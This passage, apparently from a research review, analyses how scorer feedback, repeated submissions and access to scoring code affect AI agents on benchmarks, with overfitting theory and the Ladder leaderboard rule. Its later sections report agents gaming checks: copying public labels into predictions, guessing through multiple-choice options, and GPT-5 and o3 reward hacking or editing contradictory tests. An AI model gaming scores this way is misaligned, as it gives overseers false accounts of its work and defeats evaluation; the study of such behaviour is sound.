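| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 3.3 | Yes |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3.0 | No |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.2 | No |

In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, resubmitting answers helped on every benchmark, even without feedback. Feedback added a statistically clear benefit on only two. They estimate that it multiplied the odds of eventual success by about 2.2 on Humanity's Last Exam and 1.3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

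TerminalBench shows a larger difference than SWE-Bench Pro in the table but no significant effect. In the paper's other figures, TerminalBench runs with feedback succeeded 65.8% of the time, and the average over both conditions was 65.7%, so the two conditions finished almost level. The difference in the table is larger because the runs with feedback started about four points lower on their first submission, before feedback could have affected them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the starting points were nearly equal, and the runs with feedback finished about three points ahead.

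The null result on FrontierMath is weak evidence because it rests on 12 problems.

### Why feedback helped most on exam questions

An agent answering Humanity's Last Exam can't run tests or look anything up, so nothing in its environment can show it that an answer is wrong. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, although only about a third of runs had found a correct one. Being told "incorrect" gives the agent a reason to keep looking, and submitting another short answer takes little effort. The gains continued for 12 or 13 submissions, compared with about three on FrontierMath and HealthBench.

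Persistence explains the result better than faster learning does. On Humanity's Last Exam, successful runs with feedback took about 38% more submissions than successful runs without it. Feedback probably kept agents going on long searches they would otherwise have abandoned, and some of those searches succeeded.

Some of those successes may be lucky guesses. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions so that agents couldn't work through the options, but agents could still easily guess a small whole number in a dozen tries. Grading errors explain very little of the gain. When the team checked its grading model against two stronger models, it found that the grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

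In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent can check its work by running the project's code, but its checks may miss something that the benchmark's tests require. An agent that believes its change is finished has no reason to reconsider, and 92% of the runs without feedback ended with repeated submissions. A failed verdict shows that the agent's own tests missed something. This would explain a modest gain from feedback, since most of the agent's information still comes from the code. The gain was smaller for newer models, perhaps because their own checks are better.

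On TerminalBench, an agent can often check for itself whether a program runs or a file has the right contents, so seeing the score helps less. On HealthBench, the agent learned how many points it had earned but not which rubric items it had missed, and no run earned full marks.

Agents also failed to act on much of the feedback they received. On Humanity's Last Exam, 46% of the runs with feedback ended when the agent gave the same answer three times in a row, despite being told each time that it was wrong. The figure for SWE-Bench Pro was 31%. Most of these agents apparently had nothing else to try, but a few may have been repeating a correct answer, because the grading model rejected 12% of the correct exam answers in the team's check.

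### Token budgets and feedback

Agents benefit more from a larger token budget when they get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Success rates rose by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, though the gains varied widely between models. Without feedback, five of the six models stopped improving before they reached the limit, and only 2% of runs used all their tokens.

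On the other benchmarks, the extra budget helped about as much with feedback as without it. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. An agent working on a mathematics problem can learn from its own calculations, so extra tokens can be useful even without feedback on its answers. Raising the SWE-Bench Pro limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points in both conditions.

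Extra computing can help without feedback, as the 8.3-point gain on exam questions with no feedback and no tools shows. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, The Decoder's news report on AISI's work, overstates the case in claiming that it barely helps where feedback is missing or delayed. According to the same report, budgets matter for long tasks because token use rises so quickly with task length. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed budget that allows dozens of submissions on a short task may run out before the first submission on a long one, leaving the agent with no feedback.

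Feedback also saves tokens, because an agent without it keeps working after it has succeeded, and its user pays for the extra work. AISI's curves don't include this saving, since they count tokens only up to the agent's first correct answer.

Splitting the token budget for one long run on Humanity's Last Exam among ten independent runs raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%, counting a question as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. That gain is close to the gain from feedback, and both depend on trying a greater variety of answers and having a scorer to identify the right one. Splitting the budget added less than three percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, where a run needs many tokens to produce a serious attempt.

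### Detailed feedback over many rounds

AISI's agents mostly received one bit of information per submission. *SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) gives models much more. It has 520 design problems from 14 scientific fields, such as choosing a drug dose that produces a given concentration in the blood. A simulator tests each design, and the model learns which targets the design met, which it missed and by how much. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from scratch in ten fields, first with a single design and no feedback, then with up to 5 or 20 rounds.

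| Model | 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6 | 62.5 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 | 43.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 53.0 | 55.0 |

The ranking changes with the number of rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 comes fourth with one design and first after 20 rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from third to a tie for fifth. Van Dijk and Vrkic conclude that using feedback is a separate skill from producing a good first design. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro supports this, since their scores are about the same with one design but more than 15 points apart after 20 rounds. The order at the top is less certain because each 20-round score comes from a single attempt at each of 200 problems and has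 a standard error of about three points.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from revising. If each design had an independent 29% chance of success, five designs would include at least one success 82% of the time, a higher rate than any model achieved in five rounds. Real attempts aren't independent, but extra chances and a reliable scorer could still produce much of the rise, and the benchmark has no condition with extra rounds but no feedback. The number of attempts also differs between settings, since models got three separate attempts of five rounds but only one of 20. Van Dijk and Vrkic saw models make small adjustments to failing designs that needed a different approach, which suggests that models often revise poorly even with detailed feedback.

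*EdgeBench* provides better evidence that agents can learn from earlier work during a run. The ByteDance team gave five models three 12-hour runs on each of the 134 tasks, with feedback from the judge program when they submitted work. The average score of the best, Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after twelve. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's progress closely follows the curve

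S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling the model approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that ceiling, and β sets how abruptly the score rises. Progress on single tasks is much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

S(t) is the best score so far, so extra attempts alone can make the curve rise even if the agent isn't learning. To test for this, the ByteDance team compared two ways of giving Opus 4.8 12 hours on 17 tasks. It either worked continuously or made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, with only the best result kept. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

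Both arrangements included the judge's feedback and kept the best score, so stopping can't explain the gap of 6.9 points. Revising probably accounts for part of it, but the continuous runs also kept their code and notes and didn't have to repeat the early work. The experiment had no version in which the judge gave no replies, so it can't show how much those replies contributed.

One run shows how detailed feedback can direct an agent's effort. A GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave, and the judge scored each part of the work separately. After broad changes to the signal processing stopped helping, the agent could see from these scores that its weakest results were the speed and separation of the two colliding objects. It concentrated on those and raised their score from 64.2 to 89.0 over 17 submissions. A single overall score would not have shown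 which results were weakest. Progress was still inefficient, as only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

Newer models seem to get more out of these long runs. On 18 *EdgeBench* tasks where models start from similar scores, the amount they gain in two hours has doubled about every three months since September 2025. The share of submissions that improve the score has also risen, so more frequent submissions don't explain the trend. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench. This is probably because newer models solve more of those tasks on their first submission and have less left to gain. Models rarely run out of room to improve on a task that nobody can finish in 12 hours.

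### Improving without a score

An agent can improve over a long run without feedback from the scorer if the task supplies other information. In *AREX-2*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on records of agents improving their solutions over many rounds, then tested it with and without scores.

The test with scores used Frontier-CS, a set of 188 open-ended programming problems. For up to five hours, the agent could repeatedly submit a program, see its score and revise the program. Its average best score was 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, stopped improving after two hours at 44.7, so seeing the score evidently isn't enough if a model has run out of useful changes.

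Qian and colleagues used BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, for the test without scores. The agent never learned whether its answer was right and had to decide whether to accept it, refine it or start again. Accuracy still rose from 64.8% to 84.0% as the average number of steps increased from 47 to 143. Each search can turn up new evidence, and a page that matches every detail of the question is a fairly good sign that the answer is correct.

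These figures don't measure the effect of feedback, because the two tests differ in subject, scoring and unit of effort, but they do help explain AISI's results. Feedback helped greatly on exam questions without tools, where an agent has only its own judgement to rely on. In web research, an agent can check its answer against what it finds online, so it can make progress without being told whether the answer is right.

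### Searching for an answer that passes

Feedback can raise a score without improving the work behind it. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) describes this problem in a benchmark of 97 biological data analyses, divided into 662 subtasks that often build on one another. In single-pass mode, the agent answers each subtask once and gets no feedback. In gated mode, the agent is told when an answer fails by scoring below 0.7, and it gets up to three attempts at each subtask. The best attempt counts toward the score, and the agent continues from it.

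Gated mode raised the average score of every combination of model and scaffold by 0.09 to 0.13. The best, Claude Opus 5, went from 0.57 to 0.67. This gain combines several effects, since the agent gets more attempts, keeps the best one, and starts later subtasks from better results. A fairer comparison would also allow three attempts without feedback, which Shaked and Nagisetty propose for future work.

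Agents that failed a subtask on the first attempt usually failed the next two as well. Depending on the model, agents passed 15% to 24% of subtasks on the first attempt and 22% to 34% within three. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, agents would pass 49% within three. Agents evidently tended to repeat their mistakes even when they knew the answer was wrong.

Those pass rates exclude 177 multiple-choice subtasks, because agents tended to guess until they had used up the options. With four options and three attempts, pure guessing succeeds 75% of the time. The headline gains include these subtasks.

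Shaked and Nagisetty warn that the problem is not limited to multiple-choice questions. Any signal that an answer has failed lets an agent search for one that passes without correcting its analysis. For example, an agent whose list of genes fails could loosen a statistical threshold or submit small variations of the list until one passes. Its score would rise, but a scientist who gave it a new dataset would get the same faulty analysis. They therefore treat the gains in gated mode as an upper bound on how much feedback helps agents recover. They did not measure how much of the gains came from such searching.

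*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a rough estimate, from other tasks, of how often agents search for a better score. Agents could call a tool that compared their submission with the correct test answers. The study flagged a run as a likely search if the agent called the tool at least five times and, before at least half of the repeat calls, had only edited files, without running code, since the previous call. That applied to 210 of 4,800 runs (4.4%). The rate was 10% to 15% on a task about estimating the redshift of astronomical objects, where some agents called the tool up to 111 times while adjusting the last step of their analysis.

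Removing the flagged runs hardly changed the results for Qwen-122B. Its overall performance was 0.822 without the tool, 0.923 with it and 0.922 after the removal. For Step-3.7-Flash, the removal cut the tool's benefit by almost half, from 0.024 to 0.013. The rule catches only the most obvious searching, and would miss an agent that loosens a threshold and reruns its analysis before every call.

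## When does repeated scoring lead to overfitting?

When an agent scores many versions of its work and keeps the best, how much it overfits depends mainly on how many versions it scores, how many test items the scorer uses, and whether earlier scores shape later versions. In theory, overfitting can be severe. It has been surprisingly small among people competing for prizes, and the evidence on agents is mixed.

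### Picking the highest score

Suppose an agent writes 100 solutions to a yes-or-no prediction problem, all with a true accuracy of 50%, and the scorer tests each one on 100 items. The number of correct answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring solution will therefore get about 50 + 2.5 × 5 = 62.5 items right, but it would average only 50 on another 100 items.

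More generally, if k equally good solutions have a true accuracy p and the scorer uses n items, the winner's score is too high by about

m(k) × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the result in percentage points for p = 0.5.

| Solutions scored | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
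| 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

Adding test items reduces the bias far more than scoring fewer solutions does. With 1,000 solutions and 100 items, increasing the items to 1,000 would remove about two thirds of the bias, while cutting the solutions to 100 would remove less than a quarter.

Picking the highest score is still worthwhile if the solutions differ in quality. Suppose the solutions' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the chance variation in their scores. The highest-scoring of 100 solutions will then score about 18 points above the average. About 9 of those points reflect higher true accuracy, and the other 9 are due to luck.

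The table also assumes that the solutions are independent. Versions of the same program tend to get the same items right, so 100 versions offer fewer chances for a lucky result than 100 unrelated solutions, and the bias is smaller.

### Letting earlier scores guide later submissions

So far the agent could have written all its solutions before seeing any score, but an agent with a visible scorer usually looks at each score before deciding what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies it in machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predictions for test items and the organiser hides the correct answers, called labels.

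For k submissions fixed in advance and n test items, a standard result limits the risk of a misleading score:

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 100 submissions and 100 items, the chance that at least one score is off by more than 20 points is at most 5%. With 10,000 submissions, that threshold rises only to 25 points, because the error grows in proportion to √(log k / n) for k submissions and n items.

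This guarantee requires that the submissions don't depend on the hidden labels. Every score reveals a little about those labels, so a submission that builds on earlier scores breaks the condition. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much damage this can do:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Discard every list that got less than half of the items right.
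4. For each item, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

With 100 items, the lists that survive step 3 have about 54 correct answers on average. Each list is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given item, and a majority vote combines these small advantages into a large one. By a rough calculation, the vote of 100 random lists would score about 70%, compared with 62.5% for the best single list. On new items, the vote would still get only half right.

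The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), much faster than √(log k / n). If 1,000 random lists are submitted to a leaderboard with 4,000 items, the best one will score less than 53%, but their vote will score about 61%. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard of that size and held out another 8,000 labels as a check. As submissions increased, the leaderboard score quickly became far too good, while the error on the held-out labels stayed near 50%.

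Only the last submission in this attack uses the earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to break the guarantee. An agent does something similar when it tries many small changes, keeps those that raised its score and combines them, although some of its changes, unlike the attack's random guesses, will be real improvements.

Changing how the scorer answers queries can limit overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) presents a method of answering adaptive queries in which the data needed grows with the square root of the number of queries. A hundred times as many queries then require about ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times as much for exact scores. The paper also reports that no computationally efficient method can do much better if it has to answer arbitrary queries.

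### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt get around that limit by not answering every query. A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, so their rule, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the old one. It works as follows:

1. Compute the new submission's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If this is lower than the best reported error rate by more than a fixed margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and report it as the new best.
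3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Here is an example with a margin of one percentage point.

| Submission | Actual error rate on the hidden items | Must be below | Error rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | – | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 29% | 30% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 29% | 28% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 27% | 28% |

The participant can't tell that submission 2 did better than submission 3, so they can't exploit the small difference. But they also can't see small improvements that are real, possibly including submissions 2 and 5.

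The rule works because it reveals little information. Each new best lowers the reported error rate by about one margin, so a margin of 0.01 allows roughly 100 new bests, no matter how many submissions arrive. All other replies repeat the old number. This limits how many different sequences of replies a participant could see, so the guarantee for fixed submissions can be extended to every submission in every possible sequence. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), also by Dwork and colleagues, applies the same idea to data analysis in general. An analyst can do anything with the training data but can access the held-back data only through an algorithm that checks hypotheses. Overfitting stays limited because the whole exchange can be captured in a short description.

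The table compares how many test items each arrangement needs to keep the error below ε, leaving out constant factors.

| Arrangement | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| Submissions fixed in advance, exact scores | log k / ε² |
| Adaptive submissions, exact scores | at least k / ε² |
| Adaptive submissions, Dwork and colleagues' efficient method | grows with √k |
| Adaptive submissions, Ladder (best score only) | log k / ε³ |

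Those constants matter at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 items, the Ladder's guarantee allows an error of about 22 points even with the most favourable margin. That is twice the inflation that the voting attack produces on an ordinary leaderboard of the same size. The simulated attack provides a better argument for the Ladder. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to be more effective against their rule, and the reported score was still no further off than expected from the luckiest of k random lists.

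The version used in that test sets its own margin. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and requires an improvement of at least s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Similar programs make mostly the same mistakes, so s is small and a modest improvement can count.

Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm but not that it was needed.

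The guarantee also assumes that each participant submits from only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Many agents working on a task in parallel can easily create the same problem if each has its own score history and they share what they learn.

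### Little overfitting among people

Kaggle competitions are a good test of how much overfitting repeated scoring causes in practice. Kaggle randomly divides the hidden test items into a public part, which determines the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winners. If participants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

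*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two percentage points and about as likely to be negative as positive. The top 10% of submissions, which should be the most closely fitted to the public items, showed somewhat larger differences, but in the four competitions with the most submissions, these differences were at most about one point.

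Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, and each had an obvious defect. In one, the organisers did not divide the items purely at random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had public or private test sets of between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

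Some of these results are less surprising given the size of the public test set. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, had 249,344 public items. Even if all those submissions had been independent, each with a true accuracy of 50%, luck would have raised the top public score by only about 0.4 percentage points. A speech-recognition competition with 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public items is a stricter test, because luck could have added up to about 3.6 points. Its top submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

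Some overfitting probably still occurred. Roelofs and colleagues found that most of the large competitions had more large gaps than a random division of the items would produce, especially among the top submissions. Related submissions could explain part of this, since chance tends to shift their scores in the same direction. The effects were too small to change which submissions ranked near the top.

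Blum and Hardt offer a reason for this good behaviour. If people use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest idea is clearly better than their last one, they are in effect following the Ladder. They learn most of what they know about the problem from the training data and their own experiments, and use the leaderboard only to confirm it.

### Why agents may behave differently

Agents can submit much more often than people can. Kaggle often allows five submissions a day. At that rate, it would take 45 days to make the 224 submissions that an *EdgeBench* agent made in one 12-hour run while reconstructing a gravitational-wave analysis. An agent that can run the scorer itself every minute would reach 224 in less than four hours.

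Agents may also react to smaller differences in score than people do. Many scaffolds for machine-learning tasks keep the highest-scoring version and build the next one on it, even if it leads by only a tenth of a point. A person might dismiss such a lead as noise, especially on the small test sets that agent benchmarks sometimes use, partly to keep scoring cheap and fast.

On the other hand, agents also train their models on large training sets, and successive versions of a model are closely related, which limits overfitting by agents as it does by people. Theory can't settle which of these effects is stronger.

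### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

MLE-bench, the set of 75 Kaggle competitions described earlier, doesn't show agents their test scores. An agent can ask a server whether its file of predictions is valid as often as it likes, but the server never returns a score. Kaggle often doesn't release its hidden test labels, so for most competitions Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. They compared agents with humans using Kaggle's private leaderboards, because they had seen some submissions overfit to the public ones.

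The agent therefore has to estimate its own performance, usually by holding back some of its training data for validation. In five-fold cross-validation, it divides the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until it has tested on each part, and averages the five results. When time runs out, it submits the version with the best validation score.

The solution an agent prefers isn't always its best one. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition and graded its preferred solution every hour. The number of medals generally rose, but it sometimes fell because the agent had replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one that looked better on its own validation data.

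Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such mistakes in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. Their agents spent 24 hours on each of 22 MLE-bench tasks, repeatedly drafting, debugging and improving solutions, guided by cross-validation scores. If the agents had chosen their final solution by its test score instead of its validation score, the share of attempts that won medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method. This is a large difference, given that their best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts.

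This gap, which Toledo and colleagues describe as systematic overfitting, overstates the possible benefit of better validation. Choosing the highest test score among many solutions takes advantage of luck on the test items, as in the example with 100 equally good solutions. Even an agent that knew each solution's true quality would win fewer medals than one that chose by test score.

Validation scores also seem to be a good guide during the search. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) used AIRA-dojo, the software released with *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, to test ways of choosing among 15 candidate solutions at each step. The average final score was 0.684 without guidance, 0.748 when the choice used validation scores and 0.759 when it used test scores. Validation scores thus provided about 85% of the improvement that test scores did.

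### Overfitting or unreliable measurement?

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, attributes most of the problem to how agents measured their own work. In the earlier system, each solution included its own validation code and could split the data differently. The paper argues that some solutions won because their validation items happened to be easy, and others because a bug inflated their score. One such bug gave a solution a perfect validation score, so no real improvement could replace it.

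Testing programs on the same validation items reduces the effect of chance on comparisons between them, because an unusually easy or hard set of items affects all their scores. Suppose two programs are each about 80% accurate, and on 10% of items one is right and the other is wrong. If both are tested on the same 1,000 items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. If each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 items, the standard deviation is 1.8 points.

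Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore used the same split of the labelled data for every solution. The agents trained on 80% of it. A separate program scored each solution on another 10%, whose labels the agents couldn't see, and returned only the score to guide the search. The researchers used the last 10% only to choose the final solution.

They tested this on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with three runs each, and measured the share of human competitors that the agent would have beaten.

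| Validation method | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each solution measures itself | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Fixed, hidden validation data | 71.8% | 76.0% |

When solutions computed their own scores, performance peaked early and then slipped, so the extra two days didn't help. When the data used for scoring was fixed and hidden, performance kept rising. The solution the agent chose still scored about four points below the best one on the test, and some of that gap must be luck on the test items.

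The experiment also tested directly for overfitting by comparing final solutions chosen with the data that guided the search against those chosen with the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfitted to the search data, choosing with those data should have given worse results. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept improving either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorised their validation data.

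This is convincing for the conditions tested, but the new method fixed the data split, hid the labels and moved scoring outside the agents' control all at once, so it isn't clear which change helped most. Unreliable measurement also causes overfitting in the sense used here, because an agent that picks the luckiest split gets a gain that disappears on fresh data. The results are evidence against the more worrying kind of overfitting, in which an agent gradually learns the peculiarities of a fixed scorer.

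True overfitting may still appear when agents can score more solutions. Training a model can take hours, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent with one graphics processor can test only about 1 to 20 solutions a day on the most demanding tasks. Their eight processors would allow at most a few hundred in three days. An agent could submit that many in an hour on a task where scoring takes seconds. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

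### Pressing agents to raise a public score

With the fixed, hidden validation data, agents saw their scores but not the labels. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents can see the labels too. A simulated user repeatedly asks a coding agent to improve its score on a public evaluation file, which is in the agent's workspace and contains the correct answers. Private examples that the agent never sees show whether its work has really improved.

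In a small initial test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to predict an outcome from census data, which was split into 600 training, 200 public and 200 private examples. Each model had five runs of up to ten rounds. All ten runs used the public labels to reach a public score of 100%, while private accuracy averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 first did this after 1.4 rounds on average and Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

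Overfitting without cheating can't explain a gap of 19 points. For a program with a true accuracy of 81%, the score on 200 examples has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the highest-scoring of ten independent versions would score only about 4 points above 81%.

The main experiment used 34 tasks based on Kaggle competitions, with tabular, text or image data. Thirteen models each attempted every task three times, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. GPT-5.4 reviewed the code and flagged exploitation in 403 runs, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates for the model families fit the lower number.) In a check against human reviewers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority in 92% of cases, and most of its errors were missed exploits.

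Exploitation occurred on every task and in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. The rate was 61% for the GPT models, with GPT-5.4 reaching 97%, and 27% for the Claude models. Exploitation was rare in the DeepSeek and Llama models. Models with better private scores generally exploited more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty.

These rates combine several kinds of behaviour. The table shows how often each occurred in the 1,107 rounds that GPT-5.4 flagged. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some rounds involved more than one kind.

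| What the code did | Share of flagged rounds |
|---|---|
| Copied the public labels into its predictions | 52.6% |
| Trained a model on the public labels | 47.0% |
| Used the public labels to tune settings | 9.6% |
| Took some other shortcut | 14.4% |

Copying labels is reward hacking, since the agent gets the score without predicting anything. Training on the labels is less clear-cut. The agent still builds a model, and the extra examples may even improve it slightly, but the public score no longer measures how well it handles new data. Tuning is the closest to honest overfitting, since practitioners routinely choose settings on validation data and the instructions for judging the census test explicitly allowed it. The 30% figure therefore mostly reflects agents using answers they could read, and gives little idea of how much an agent overfits when it sees only its score.

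The families also differed in method. GPT models copied in 94% of their flagged rounds, while Claude models trained on the labels in 71% of theirs. A perfect score stopped the run, so many GPT runs ended soon after copying, leaving the agent little time to improve its actual model.

The gap between public and private scores is not a reliable sign of what an agent has done. On a task to write out Russian text in its spoken form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private. On a task to locate characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 also used the public answers directly, and scored 1.00 in public and 0.00 in private. An honest agent could easily show a gap of about 0.03 by chance on a small test set, so someone has to read the code to tell whether an agent copied the answers.

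### The effect of pressure and instructions

Chen, Lau and colleagues then varied the tone of the user's messages, using four models and three tasks, with one run for each combination. The gentlest user wrote messages such as "Nice improvement", the high-pressure user used several exclamation marks to demand a clear jump in the score, and the most extreme user swore at the agent. The last column gives the agents' average rank on private data, where 1 is best.

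| Pressure | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation | Private performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 of 12 | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 7 of 12 | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| High | 9 of 12 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Extreme | 5 of 12 | 12.2 | 0.31 |

More pressure led to earlier exploitation and worse private results, at least up to the high level. The apparent recovery under extreme pressure could easily be due to chance, since there were only 12 runs. The main experiment used high pressure by default, so the 30% rate might have been lower with a more patient user.

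Instructions had a larger effect. With the default prompt, agents exploited the labels in all 12 runs. When the prompt described the public examples as a held-out test and included an instruction to treat them that way, agents still exploited the labels in nine runs. An explicit ban on using the labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced this to one run. In the Russian task, Sonnet 4.6 first proposed copying the answers, then reread the instruction and continued with ordinary methods.

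The default prompt mentioned that the public file contained labels and didn't forbid agents from using them, so some of the behaviour may reflect a loose reading of the task more than a willingness to break rules.

An agent that obeys a ban on using the labels can still overfit, because it sees its public score after every round. Only two of the 34 tasks have more than the 10,000 public examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. One task, predicting which Titanic passengers survived, has just 45. If an agent scored 30 independent versions on those 45 examples, each with a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score would be about 12 percentage points too high by luck, even if the agent never opened the label file.

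## Does access to the scorer lead to reward hacking?

Agents hack a scorer far more often when they can read or edit it than when they can't. Letting them submit repeatedly and see the results has a much smaller effect. Hiding the scorer makes many hacks impossible, but agents may still look for the answers elsewhere or try to reach the scorer.

### METR's comparison of two suites

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench and about 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's two main suites. An agent can usually read the scoring code on RE-Bench but usually cannot see the scorer on HCAST. METR suggested that the visible code could explain the difference.

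Later writers have overstated this result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, write that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of METR's evaluation runs, but that figure fits only RE-Bench. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking* reports 43 times as much hacking "when scoring functions are visible", which is simply the ratio between the two suites (30 / 0.7 ≈ 43). The suites also differ in ways other than visibility, and these could affect the rate:

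- RE-Bench tasks are generally harder, and agents may cheat more when they can't make honest progress.
- A hack can keep raising the score on an open-ended RE-Bench problem. On a pass-or-fail HCAST task, an agent gains nothing by cheating once its honest solution is good enough.
- Some RE-Bench tasks reward speed, and a short running time may be easier to fake than a correct answer.
- METR ran the two suites with different scaffolds.
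- Cheating is harder to spot from HCAST's capped scores, so METR may have missed more cases there.
- METR's count covers only six RE-Bench tasks. If o3 cheated every time on two of them and never on the rest, its overall rate would be about a third, so the 30% could come from very few tasks.

Visible scoring code is a plausible cause, but this comparison can't show how large its effect is.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

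*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied agents' access to the tests while keeping the tasks the same. It took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, one altered test requires a counting function to return 3 for an input where the right answer is 2.

Under the main instructions, agents were to follow the written description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. An agent that passes an impossible task has therefore disobeyed these instructions to satisfy the test, so its pass rate on these tasks is its cheating rate.

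The tasks included 103 difficult programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified. Each came in two versions. In the "one-off" version, one test expected a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, a new test contradicted an existing one, so no consistent program could pass both. For the software repairs, Zhong and colleagues kept only altered tests that rejected both the project's real fix and a submission that changed nothing.

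By default, an agent could read and edit the tests, submit several times, and received feedback about failed tests. Under these conditions, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the access and the number of submissions on the software repairs.

| What the agent could do | Cheating rate | Effect on the original, solvable tasks |
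|---|---|---|
| Neither read nor edit the tests | Near zero | Success rate fell |
| Read the tests but not change them | In between | Success rate recovered |
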